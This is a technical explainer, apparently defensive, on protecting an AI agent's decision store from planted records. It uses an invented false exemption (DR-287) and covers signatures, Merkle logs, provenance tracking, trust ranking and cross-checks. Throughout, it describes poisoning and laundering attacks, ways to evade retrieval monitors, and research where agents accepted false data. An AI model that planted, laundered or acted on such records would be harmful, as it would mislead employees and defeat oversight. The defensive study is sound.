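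In the test, 18 planted documents scored 1.485 or 1.544 and eight genuine ones scored zero, so the scores separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers chose the threshold, 1.4848, on those same 26 documents, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on new ones. The scores of 1.544 also exceed the published formula's maximum for three questions, which is 1.5 because three vectors cannot all point more than 120 degrees away from one another. The researchers may have used a different scale in their software. That wouldn't affect the separation, but a company couldn't copy the threshold.

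The high threshold would also miss some planted documents. In the wider study, some appeared in only two of the three agents' search results and still made one agent break the rule. The formula would give such a document about a third of the score of one that appeared in all three, so it would not be flagged. A threshold just above zero would catch it but might flag many more genuine documents.

Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker can't evade the monitor without weakening the attack. They rewrote five planted documents in five ways each, so that a narrower range of searches would return them. Eleven of the 25 versions fell below the monitor's threshold, and all eleven lost their effect. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could instead plant several narrow documents, one for each agent.

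The argument assumes that an attack has to reach several agents. DR-287 needs to appear only when someone asks about sending customer data to Norvane, so its score could be zero. DR-112 applies to questions about suppliers, marketing lists, backups and audits. The monitor could therefore flag DR-112, the genuine rule, and pass DR-287, the false exemption. General policies are often the most important records in a store, and they ought to appear for many kinds of question.

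A company could instead watch for changes in use, such as a new record appearing in searches that used to return only DR-112. A genuine supersession would cause the same change, so someone would have to check the approval for this alert too. Usage monitoring also can't detect anything before the first search. If nobody asked about Norvane before January, the log would have been empty during the two months when DR-287 was easiest to remove.

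### About 52 alerts for two false records

Suppose the company adds 1,000 records over several years and two of them are false. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The expected numbers of alerts are

- correct alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

The company gets about 52 alerts, of which about two are right. A reviewer who opens an alert has a 3.5% chance of finding a false record. Genuine records outnumber false ones by 499 to 1, so even a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of genuine records will produce mostly wrong alerts.

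The proportion of false records is invented, since nobody knows the real one, but it would have to be much higher for most alerts to be right. If 20 of the 1,000 records were false, about 27% of the alerts would be right. With A-MemGuard's results from the policy-document test (50% recall and 80% false positives), checking 1,000 records, two of them false, would raise almost 800 alerts, one of them correct.

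With two false records, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18% for half of the alerts to be right. To be 95% confident that a detector's true rate was below that, the company would need to test it on roughly 1,700 genuine records, even if it raised no false alarms. The test of retrieval monitoring used eight genuine documents, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 31%. Deshmukh and Das also complain that existing defences do not guarantee a limit on false positives that still holds when the language model changes.

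Whether 52 alerts are too many depends on how the company handles them. If each alert leads to a short message to the named approver, the company can manage that number over several years. If the software automatically rejects every flagged record, it blocks about 50 genuine decisions along with the two false ones.

The company can also limit the search to records that supersede an earlier decision. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records do so, including both false ones. The same detector would then give about seven alerts, of which about two would be right. This estimate is optimistic, because genuine changes of policy are the records most likely to confuse a detector. With only 100 records to check, though, the company could skip the detector and ask the named approver to confirm each one, so the security board would see DR-287 before any agent did.

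## Proving who made a record and that it has not changed

If the security board confirms every supersession, the company also needs a way to show later that the board gave each confirmation and that nobody has edited the record since. Cryptography can supply evidence for both, but it can't show that a record describes the board's decision correctly.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a hash of 64 characters.

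Suppose the board secretary hashes DR-112 in March 2025 and someone narrows its scope in June. The hashes below are made up and shortened.

| Version of DR-112 | Scope | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| March | Every customer export | 4f9a1c07… |
| June | Exports to new suppliers | b2036de8… |

Anyone who kept the March hash can see that the text has changed. But if the only copy of the hash is in the same database as the record, whoever edits the scope can also replace the hash.

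A digital signature solves this problem. The secretary keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In simplified form,

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the record)

Verify(public key, hash of the text on file, signature) = valid or invalid.

The March text passes this check, but the June text fails because the signature was made for the hash 4f9a1c07 and the text now hashes to b2036de8. The attacker can't make a new valid signature without the secretary's private key.

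The signer and the checker must convert the record to bytes in the same way, or a harmless difference in field order would look like tampering. *MemLineage*, which signs every entry in an agent's memory, therefore prescribes one exact encoding. The paper also raises the concern that a looser rule could let an attacker make two different entries that share a signature.

The status line needs special treatment because it can change after approval. Including it in the signature would make the signature invalid when the record is genuinely superseded, but leaving it out would leave the line unprotected. The company can avoid this by leaving DR-112 unchanged and storing each supersession as a separate signed statement. *MutMem*, a memory system for agents, similarly handles corrections by keeping the old version, adding a new one and explicitly linking the two.

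### From a chain to a Merkle log

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal that one has been deleted. If someone deletes one record from a store of 400, the other 399 signatures remain valid.

A hash chain protects the sequence by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, keeps its audit records in such a chain. Editing one record breaks every later link, and the checking software reports the first break.

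An attacker who controls the whole database can recalculate all the later hashes, so someone outside it has to keep a recent hash. A chain is also slow to check, because to prove that DR-112 belongs to it, the store has to supply every link from DR-112 to the hash the reader holds.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

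```
           root
         /      \
      H12        H34
     /   \      /   \
   H1    H2   H3    H4
```

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the store supplies H4 and H12, which form an inclusion proof. The reader hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the root. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, and nine levels hold 512, so a proof for one of 400 records needs at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes. *MemMark* (2026) stores the proof with each record when an agent's session ends, so that a reader can still check a surviving record against the signed root if other parts of the log are lost.

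A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor kept the root of the four-entry log and two more entries have arrived. The new root is

new root = H(old root ‖ H56),

where H56 covers the two new entries. The store supplies H56, and the auditor repeats the calculation. If someone had removed the second entry and rebuilt the tree, the old root would no longer fit, and no value of H56 that anyone could find would make the calculation work.

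The best-known logs of this kind cover website certificates, the files that tie a public key to a web address. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that anyone can audit and search for suspect certificates. Browsers and other programs are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. The document has experimental status and replaces an earlier standard, whose tree design *MemLineage* and *MutMem* both follow.

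A company could apply the same idea to decisions. Agents would refuse records that weren't in the log, and the security board would get a notice of every new entry in its name. DR-287 would still get into the log, but the notice would show the board a decision it had never made.

The log has to cover changes as well as new records. *MemLineage* handles a deletion by adding an entry that names the deleted item and gives the reason, so nobody can remove an item without a record of it. Privacy law may require a company to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* allows for this by clearing the encrypted contents of a record while leaving its row and hash in the chain.

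### Rollback and dated log heads

Suppose someone restores a backup from February 2025, when DR-058 still allowed suppliers to receive unencrypted exports. Every hash and signature in the backup is valid because the backup matches the store as it was then.

To expose the rollback, the log's operator regularly signs a log head, a short statement that gives the number of entries, the root hash and the time. If an agent's software has already received a head from June 2025, it can reject one from February. The Update Framework, a set of rules for distributing software updates securely, similarly aims to stop an attacker from making a computer install a version older than one it already has a record of.

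A newly installed agent has no earlier head to compare with a new one, so heads also need an expiry date. If the operator signs a new head every morning and each is valid for a day, the agent will reject the February head. Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" in its explainer *Why does it need to be so TUF?*. The explainer describes them as by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework because they address a fairly narrow threat. They are easier to justify for a decision store, where restoring an old version is a simple way to change what is allowed.

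The Update Framework also guards against combinations of files that never existed together. In a decision store, an attacker might pair the current records with an old list of supersessions. A head that covers both the records and the list prevents this.

Heads are useful only if people outside the store keep copies. An operator who holds the signing key could remove DR-112, build a new log and sign a new head with today's date. An auditor with an old head would notice when the consistency proof failed. The operator could also show different logs to different departments, and the departments would discover this only by comparing heads.

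The choice of where to keep the copies decides whom the reader has to trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares five arrangements for logs of agents' tool calls:

| Where the evidence is anchored | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the system | The system's operator |
| A signed digest | The signing key |
| A transparency log | The log's operator |
| A time-stamping service | The service's operator |
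| A blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running |

For most companies' decision records, a time-stamping service or the company's auditor is probably enough. *Mandato* (2026) logs agents' actions under signed mandates and regularly has the log's Merkle roots sealed and time-stamped. An auditor can then check that the log is complete and unchanged without trusting the company that runs it.

### Who may replace a decision

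A valid signature identifies a key, but the store also has to check whether the holder of that key may decide the question. The company therefore needs a list of who may approve decisions on each subject, with entries such as "customer exports: any two of the three security board members".

The store should look up DR-112's subject in this list, not the subject stated in DR-287. Otherwise, the purchasing team could file the exemption under "supplier relations", approve it within its own powers and retire a security rule. Membership also changes, so the store has to check each approval against the list as it stood on the date of the approval.

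Anyone who can edit the list can make themselves an approver, so the list needs stronger protection than the records. In The Update Framework, a quorum of "root" key holders must sign any change that assigns keys to narrower roles, according to Sigstore. The company could keep its root keys offline and use them only when the board's membership changes.

The approvers should sign a statement that names both records, gives their hashes and sets the date of the change. If they signed only "supersession approved", an attacker could attach the approval to another record. When *MutMem* changes how prominently a memory appears in searches, the signature similarly covers the company, the memory, and the old and new values, so nobody can reuse it for a different change.

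Requiring two signatures also reduces the damage from a stolen key. Suppose each of the three members has a 5% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

These figures are invented, and the three members may not be independent of each other. If one administrator can control all three members' laptops, someone who steals a single password might be able to sign as the whole board.

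The Update Framework assumes that some keys will be stolen. It calls for fast replacement and revocation of keys, and for very little trust in keys that are online or that software uses automatically. In a decision store, a key that an agent uses to sign drafts shouldn't be valid for approving anything.

### What Git already provides

Teams that keep decision records next to their code usually store them in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. Git identifies each saved change, or commit, by a hash of the files and the previous commit's identifier, so its history is already a hash chain. Authors can sign their commits, and hosting services can refuse a change until a second person has reviewed it.

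With both features switched on, an outsider would find it hard to plant DR-287. But an administrator can usually switch off the review rule or replace a branch's history, and only people with an older copy would notice. The hosting service normally stores the approval in its database rather than in the signed commit. A rule that accepts any reviewer also lets two engineers approve an exemption that only the security board may grant. Some services let a team name the required reviewers for particular files, which comes closer to a proper rule on who may approve what.

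### The five kinds of tampering

| Tampering | Signature on each record | Hash chain | Merkle log with dated heads kept outside | Signed approval of every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | Caught unless the forger has an accepted key | Logged but not judged | Logged but not judged, though the board can spot it | Caught unless the forger has enough approvers' keys |
| Altered field | Caught | Caught if an outsider kept a later hash | Caught | Caught |
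| Deleted record | Missed | Caught if an outsider kept a later hash | Caught | Missed if someone deletes it directly from the database |
| False supersession | Caught if the link needs its own signature | Logged but not judged | Logged but not judged, though the board can spot it | Caught unless the forger has enough approvers' keys |
| Old version restored | Missed | Caught only by a reader who kept a later hash | Caught | Missed if the old version has its own valid approvals |

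The log and the approvals each protect against attacks that the other does not. An attacker could delete DR-112 or restore an old backup if the system had only approvals. A log alone would accurately record when DR-287 arrived, but agents would still use that record.

The approvals also have to stay attached to the record so that any reader can check them. If only the data-entry form enforces the approval requirement, someone can bypass it by writing directly to the database. The shared database session that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied would have allowed this.

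### What it costs

Few agent systems had any of these protections in early 2026. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of agents' logs on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains, and signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

The computing cost is low. All the figures below are medians.

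| System | Operation | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemLineage* | Sign and log a new entry | 0.21 ms | Not reported |
| *MemLineage* | Check and label eight retrieved entries | 0.72 ms | Not reported |
| *MutMem* | Make one signed change | 4.9 ms | 966 bytes (mean) |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Chain, Merkle tree and signature for one logged event | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes |

The systems did different amounts of work on different machines, so the table doesn't show which is fastest. *MutMem*'s figure also comes from only 20 changes. Even at that rate, 400 signed changes would take about two seconds and use less than 400 kilobytes. Checking the records a language model reads often takes less time than a single call to the model.

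*MemLineage* reports that producing an inclusion proof took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 with 256, which suggests a problem for larger stores. It says the time grows with the number of levels in the tree, but the time rose 18-fold while the levels only doubled, from four to eight. The software probably recalculates much of the tree for every proof. If the time keeps growing at that rate, a proof would take only about half a millisecond with 400 entries, but more than a second with a million. Storing the intermediate hashes should prevent this slowdown.

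None of the evaluations of these systems measured the work people would have to do, such as looking after keys, replacing lost ones and finding two board members to approve an urgent change. For a company with a few hundred decisions, this work will almost certainly cost more than the computing.

### Valid signatures on false records

An authorised person can sign a false record. If the board secretary invents the Norvane exemption and only one signature is required, DR-287 passes every check. A second signature helps only if the second person knows what the board decided and doesn't sign out of habit.

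*MutMem*'s poisoning test shows the same limit on a larger scale. The system returns only memories whose signed history it has verified, and its developer added 500 false passages aimed at 100 questions. With signatures as the only protection, false passages appeared in the top five results for 94 of the questions. They disappeared when the system also used labels from a suspicious-content detector. That detector flags passages when several in one session share an unusual opening, so it probably wouldn't flag a single record like DR-287.

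A thief with a stolen key can produce valid signatures. The company can revoke the key when it discovers the theft, but must then decide which earlier signatures to trust. It can't rely on the date in the record, because a thief who signs in June can enter a date from the previous November. A log head with an outside time stamp can show that the record wasn't in the log in November. The company can keep the records signed before the theft and ask the approvers to confirm the later ones.

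An attacker may not need to steal a key if the store makes keys easy to replace. The first version of *MemLineage*'s key list let someone register a new key under an existing name. A partly trusted administrator could have used this to attach an attacker's key to the board secretary's name. The software now refuses duplicate registrations and treats changing a key as a separate operation.

A signed record can also be wrong by mistake. If software records a postponed exemption as approved and signs the record with its own key, the signature is valid but the record is false. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which software that writes agents' memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack. The store should therefore distinguish signatures that mean "this program extracted the text" from those that mean "the board approved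 it", and only the second kind should make a record canonical.

*MemLineage* compares signatures alone with its full system in three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped the first attack, in which a writer without a registered key added false entries. They failed in the second, where the false entries were signed with the agent's own key, and in the third, where the agent summarised a hostile document and signed the summary. The full system, which also tracks the earlier entries each new one came from, stopped all three. Because the attacks followed fixed scripts, the results show how the defence works but don't predict how often it would succeed.

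### Why the origin has to be fixed at writing

Tracking derivations has its own weakness. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can manipulate both a record's content and its derivation history. The agent can paraphrase hostile text as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several planted items can appear to confirm one another. Louck calls a defence "malleable" if such a step can raise its trust in an item without anyone trustworthy having endorsed it. In symbols, a defence D is malleable if

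D(τ(x)) > D(x)

for some item x and some combination of these steps τ.

Louck modelled an agent that writes to memory, retrieves and acts, and had a program check every state the model could reach. The property to protect was that no item from an untrusted source could cause an important action, such as a payment, without independent trusted confirmation or fresh approval from the user. There were three results:

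- Any defence that decides from content, or from a derivation history that depends on content, can fail. The program found a failure in three steps: write untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- With the recording of origins at writing switched off, the system could also reach a failure.
- When the system fixed each item's origin at writing, and raised its trust only after confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user, the property held in all 3,270 reachable states.

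The proof depends on strong assumptions. The software must know and authenticate the true channel through which each item arrived, and the attacker must be unable to forge origins, break the cryptography or control how users give approval. The model was also small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. Louck extends the third result to larger systems with a further machine check and an argument by hand, so the extension is not fully machine-checked.

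Louck then tested five approaches with eight language models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundered attack succeeded | Legitimate, confirmed action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
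| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This table is weaker evidence than it seems because Louck represented each rival approach by a simple rule, and some of those rules accept laundered items by design. A separate test that used a real language model to judge content is more convincing. When Louck set the judge to allow all legitimate actions, 26% of laundered attacks got through, and the only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

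The first result still allows some uses of derivation history. Louck's own system needs it, because a summary gets the lowest trust level of the texts that went into it. Louck's software counts everything it passed to the model or tool as a source, whereas a malleable system may use another model to judge which sources mattered. *MemLineage* has one mode that counts every retrieved entry, which is close to Louck's rule. But by default it treats an entry with no recorded source as trusted, and its developers found that an attack succeeds if its source is missing from the history or if the judging model gives that source too little weight.

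In the invented company, the store's software would record which account and channel DR-287 came through, in a field that the writer can't edit. The January review and the April summary would then inherit DR-287's origin, however official they sounded. But a single supplier email among an agent's sources would lower the status of its whole report. This matters less in a decision store than elsewhere, because an agent's report shouldn't count as a decision.

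The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a common vocabulary for describing a record's origins. It distinguishes entities (such as documents), the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. In PROV's terms, the April summary is an entity produced by a summarising activity that used the January review. But a PROV description can still be false, so the store's own software should write and sign it.

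The two confirming sources in Louck's system also have to be independent. In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources from the same organisation were just as easy to exploit when the software counted them separately, but the attack failed when the software treated them as one. By Louck's definition, independent sources must be administered separately and share no source of data, so two board members who use the same company login system might not qualify.

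For a decision store, the main limitation of Louck's guarantee is that it covers an agent's actions but not its answers. It would apply if the agent itself tried to send the unencrypted export to Norvane. If an employee only asks whether Norvane is exempt, the agent may still repeat the false claim, although the system can show where the claim came from. Karunanidhi, whose own defence relies on trust labels, accepts that its results hold only if an attacker can't change the labels. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* adds that Louck protects memories between sessions but not the summaries an agent makes of a long, ongoing conversation. It proposes checking permissions against the user's complete messages instead of a summary.

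### When the signed record is not what the agent reads

Agents often read from a search index instead of the signed record. The index may contain passages from the record, a summary of it, or knowledge graph entries that software extracted from it. The signature on DR-112 covers only the original text, so someone can alter the indexed copy while the original still passes every check.

The knowledge graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked was such a copy, of a company's code. They say the attack was possible partly because individual entries had no provenance and were not checked against the authoritative source. Their false entry for a newer software package, for example, required no change to the registry that distributes the real packages, so signatures in that registry would not have stopped it.

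The store can link each derived item to its source record by saving that record's number and hash with the item. How much this proves depends on the kind of item.

| What the agent reads | How software can check it against the signed record |
|---|---|
| An exact passage | Find the same words in the record |
| A field, such as the approver | Compare it with the same field in the record |
| A graph entry that a model extracted | Repeat the extraction, though the result may differ |
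| A summary | No exact check; a person or another model has to compare the meaning |

A program can also sign a summary, but the signature shows only which program wrote it. The hash of the source shows which version of the record the program had, so the store can at least mark the summary as outdated when the board replaces that version.

Proving who made a record is harder when memory software rewrites its entries, because an origin label saved inside the text may not survive. Louck tested the origin-based defence with Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to extract and merge facts, and kept the labels in a separate log that Mem0 couldn't change. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it. The defence blocked no legitimate actions.

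Tampering with the index can also hide a record. If an attacker replaces DR-112's embedding vector with one for an unrelated subject, the record's text and signature stay the same, but searches about customer exports no longer find it. Checking the retrieved records can't reveal this, because DR-112 isn't among them. The company can regularly rebuild the index from the signed records and compare the old vectors with the new ones, which should be quick for 400 records. An agent can also look up the list of current decisions on a subject without using the similarity search.

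## Using provenance and cross-checks when an agent answers

The company's store can now hold evidence of which channel DR-287 came through and whether the security board signed it. An employee who asks about Norvane will still get the wrong answer if the search software and the agent ignore that evidence. The software and the agent can use it to rank records, limit what a doubtful record may influence, compare a claim with a second source, and check that a decision is still in force.

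### Ranking trusted records higher

The memory system that Karunanidhi tested gives each entry m a score for a question q:

score(m) = w_s × sim(q, m) + w_t × trust(m) + other terms.

Here sim is the text similarity, and w_s and w_t are the weights given to similarity and trust. The value of trust(m) depends on the entry's trust label: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, and up to 1 for the system's own configuration. The other terms cover how useful the entry has been, its age and its provenance metadata.

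Suppose DR-112 has an internal label and a similarity of 0.55 to the employee's question. DR-287 came through an untrusted channel and has a similarity of 0.87. These two values are invented, but the gap of 0.32 is the one Karunanidhi measured between false entries and genuine evidence. If the other terms are equal, the scores are:

| Weights | DR-112 | DR-287 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity 0.60, trust 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.435 | 0.60 × 0.87 + 0 = 0.522 | DR-287 |
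| Similarity 0.45, trust 0.35 | 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.4925 | 0.45 × 0.87 + 0 = 0.3915 | DR-112 |

An internal entry stays ahead of an untrusted one only while the untrusted entry's lead in similarity is smaller than

margin = w_t × 0.7 / w_s.

The margin is 0.175 with the weights in the first row, which were the product's default, and 0.544 with the heavier trust weight in the second. A lead of 0.32 therefore exceeds the first margin but not the second.

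Karunanidhi measured the agent's accuracy on the same 120 questions with three versions of the memory.

| What carried the untrusted label | Trust ignored | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false entries | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| The false entries and many harmless ones | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| The true evidence, with no false entries present | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

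The default weight made no measurable difference. The heavier weight helped in the first two versions, but the result of 0.700 overstates the benefit. None of the harmless entries labeled untrusted contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi treats that result as an upper bound.

In the last row, the true evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel. The heavier weight kept all of it out of the search results for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 0.0417, though the agent said in 96% of its answers that it didn't know. If only a tenth of the evidence carried the untrusted label, Karunanidhi expects the agent would lose about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

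The heavier weight, which Karunanidhi describes as a disguised exclusion filter, shut out all the genuine evidence that had the same label as the false entries, but it let some of the false entries through. In the first version of the memory, they took up 8.8% of the retrieved places, or about 1.3 of 15, because their wording was so close to the questions that they could outrank the weaker trusted entries.

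A company could cause this problem by accident. If it moved its old decisions from a wiki and labelled all imported text untrusted, questions about customer exports might no longer bring up DR-112. An attacker who could get a genuine record relabelled as untrusted would achieve the same result without deleting anything. Ranking also doesn't protect against an insider. If someone planted DR-287 through an internal account, both records would get 0.7 for trust, and the more similar one would win however heavily trust was weighted. An age term could make things worse by favouring the newer, planted record, even though a standing rule doesn't weaken over time.

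Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight in this formula can resist a determined attacker without also excluding genuine untrusted evidence. That conclusion rests partly on argument, since the experiment tried only two settings and one embedding model. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota that would cap the share of retrieval slots untrusted entries may fill. An attacker couldn't exceed the cap by writing entries that match the question more closely, and some untrusted evidence could still get through. As of August 2026, Karunanidhi had neither built nor tested the quota.

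A quota has two likely weaknesses in a decision store. First, a single place may be enough for a convincing false supersession, since Lu and colleagues' attack used one document per question. Second, false entries could take every place the quota allows. Karunanidhi's attacker had three entries per question, all closer to the question than the genuine evidence, and they would fill a quota of three.

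When an agent asks what the company decided, a store can avoid this trade-off by searching only records with a valid approval and listing other material separately as background. This filter loses little if the approvals are complete, because an unapproved memo isn't a decision. But if the board never signed its older decisions, the search will miss them until someone collects the missing approvals.

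### Restricting what untrusted text may influence

Information-flow control limits what data from a given source can affect. Software labels each piece of data and passes the labels on as the agent works. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the lowest label among them, as in Louck's system. The software then checks the label before an important step, such as sending a file. An untrusted web page might contribute to a summary, for example, but it couldn't choose the recipient of a payment. The software doesn't need to judge whether the web page is true.

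FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. Ahad and colleagues report that it stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. But in their own test with planted policy documents, it lost most of its labels when the session ended.

Ahad and colleagues compared FIDES with their own method, and they accept that FIDES's designers didn't mean it to cover later sessions. The result is no reason to think that information-flow control is the wrong approach.

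Their method, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, makes two changes to the memory software:

1. When someone uploads a document from outside, the software saves the label "external" in the document's metadata.
2. When a search returns a document with that label, the software deletes any text that matches a pattern for instructions to include particular data fields. The agent sees only what remains.

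This blocked 107 of the 110 pairings of a planted document with a model, or 97.3%. The results varied by subject and model. The method blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but it worked less well with gpt-oss-20b and Mistral 7B. Those two models kept including patient identifiers after the software removed the instruction, apparently because the agents' earlier reports contained many clinical field names. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the two models' size, but Mistral 7B is no larger than the models that did better.

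The labels worked, surviving in all 55 demonstrations the researchers checked. The deletion step is weaker because it goes back to judging text. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid matching the pattern. DR-287 wouldn't need rewording, because it contains no instruction to include a field. A pattern broad enough to delete the exemption for Norvane would probably delete genuine exemptions too.

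A decision store could keep the persistent label and replace the text pattern with rules about use:

| Use of a record labelled external | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Answering "What does Norvane claim about its exemption?" | Yes, with the label visible |
| Giving background in a report | Yes, with the label visible |
| Narrowing or replacing a canonical decision | No, unless the approvers sign the change |
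| Serving as the only support for "Yes, you may" | No |
| Causing an agent to send customer data | No |

These rules extend the method of Ahad and colleagues, who didn't test any similar rules. The fourth rule matters because controls on actions, such as Louck's, don't stop an agent from telling an employee that Norvane is exempt.

The lowest-label rule could also make warnings too common, because a single email from Norvane about a delivery date would cause the whole answer to be labeled external. Employees will stop noticing a warning that appears on most answers. The agent could instead read only approved records and state the decision, then read the other material and add anything useful under that material's label.

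Both the rules and the labels depend on where a record entered the store. An employee who copies Norvane's claim into an internal memo gives it an internal label unless the software traces the copying, so the rule on replacing a decision should require the board's approval whatever the label. The label is more useful for the many other documents that nobody has time to approve.

### Asking a second source

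The agents that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked had nothing to check the false graph entries against. In a follow-up, the researchers gave three models a second tool that searched the source code. The knowledge graph described a safety check, but the code search found no such function.

| Model | Valid trials | Accepted the claim | Pointed out the contradiction | Rejected the claim | Mixed answer |
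|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Acceptance fell from 100% with the graph alone to between 0% and 25%. The agents mostly reported the contradiction and recommended an investigation, which is what an employee asking about Norvane would need.

The samples are very small. Zero acceptances in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and two in eight with anything from 3% to 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate would also have been 40% instead of zero if the researchers had counted its four mixed answers as acceptances, as they did in the main experiment. Even so, the drop from near-universal acceptance is too large to be chance.

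The choice of second source probably matters a lot, since an agent that searched the team's work records explained away the missing evidence. Source code is different because a function that exists must be in it, so a failed search is strong evidence that the function doesn't exist. Board minutes work the same way only if the company requires every decision to be recorded in them and the agent knows this rule.

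The second source must also be independent of the store, which rules out the purchasing team's review and the April supplier summary. The minutes are a better choice if the board's secretary keeps them in another system with separate accounts. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that an attacker could tamper with both sources, but would need access to both. In their example, changing the code would also require getting past a reviewer.

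Cross-checking every answer would be slow, and some decisions have no second source. The company could require a cross-check when a record grants an exception or replaces an earlier decision, and when the answer would let data or money leave the company. DR-287 meets all these conditions.

### Warnings and self-review

Telling the agent to be careful didn't provide the same benefit when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested it. They tried increasingly strict system prompts that told the models to verify tool output independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised, but the prompts had no measurable effect. The models' reasoning mentioned the instruction, and the models then accepted the false data. The researchers give no sample size for this result. The agents also seem to have had only the graph to consult, in which case they couldn't have followed the instruction to verify.

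The researchers also asked models to reconsider their answers. In one version, they asked in general terms whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. In another, they named the suspicious entry and asked whether an attacker could have planted it. The table shows how often each model then doubted the data, as a share of 30 trials.

| Follow-up question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
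|---|---|---|---|
| General, with false data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| General, with genuine data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Naming the entry, with false data | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

The general question raised doubts about false and genuine data equally often. The agent's doubts about DR-287 wouldn't help an employee tell whether the record was genuine, because the agent would express the same doubts about DR-112.

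Asking about a specific entry looks far more successful, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues give no figures for the same question about genuine data. A model asked whether an attacker could have invented a particular record may agree that it's possible even when the record is genuine. The test tool also returned the same reply to every query, which may have made the models suspicious when they looked again. Somebody also has to suspect the right record before asking about it. Software could automatically ask about every supersession, but without a false positive rate the company can't tell whether the answers would be useful.

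Agents that were shown the store's history could see that the safety check was missing from an earlier copy of the graph, and they flagged it as a recent addition. The history did not help them with altered entries. A planted decision also looks normal in the history. The store had no Norvane exemption in October 2025, but that would also be true if the board had approved the exemption in November.

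### Read-only access

Some of these defences would be less necessary if agents couldn't change the store. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the main barrier. It often takes one change to the database connection, works with any model and raises no false alarms.

| Still possible with read-only agents? | Why |
|---|---|
| Planting DR-287 through an agent's database tool | No. The database refuses the write |
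| Planting it through an administrator's stolen account | Yes. That account can still write |
| Getting a false sentence into a transcript that software turns into a record | Yes. The import software needs to write |
| Compromising the software that feeds the store | Yes, for the same reason |
| Retrieving a false record that is already there | Yes. Reading is all it takes |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues base this assessment on how database permissions work, and didn't repeat their attacks against a read-only connection. There is little reason to doubt the assessment as long as the database enforces the restriction, but instructing the agent not to write would be no substitute.

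Read-only access also stops agents from saving their own drafts and reports, so agents could write those to a separate area that the decision search doesn't cover. The purchasing team would still get its review of Norvane, but the June search for company decisions wouldn't return the review as confirmation of DR-287. Someone authorized to approve decisions could move a draft into the store after checking it.

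### Checking that a decision is still current

A record can be genuine and signed but still out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested whether agents discover outdated records when they can't check every one. An agent received six short notes about a company's past, each linked to a source record. It could open only two of those records before choosing one of five actions.

According to one note, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not repeat it. The ban had been withdrawn in a later record, but nobody had updated the note. Then a competitor cut its prices a second time, which made the discount tempting. An agent that opened the note's source would have seen the original record, its status, and the newer record that replaced it.

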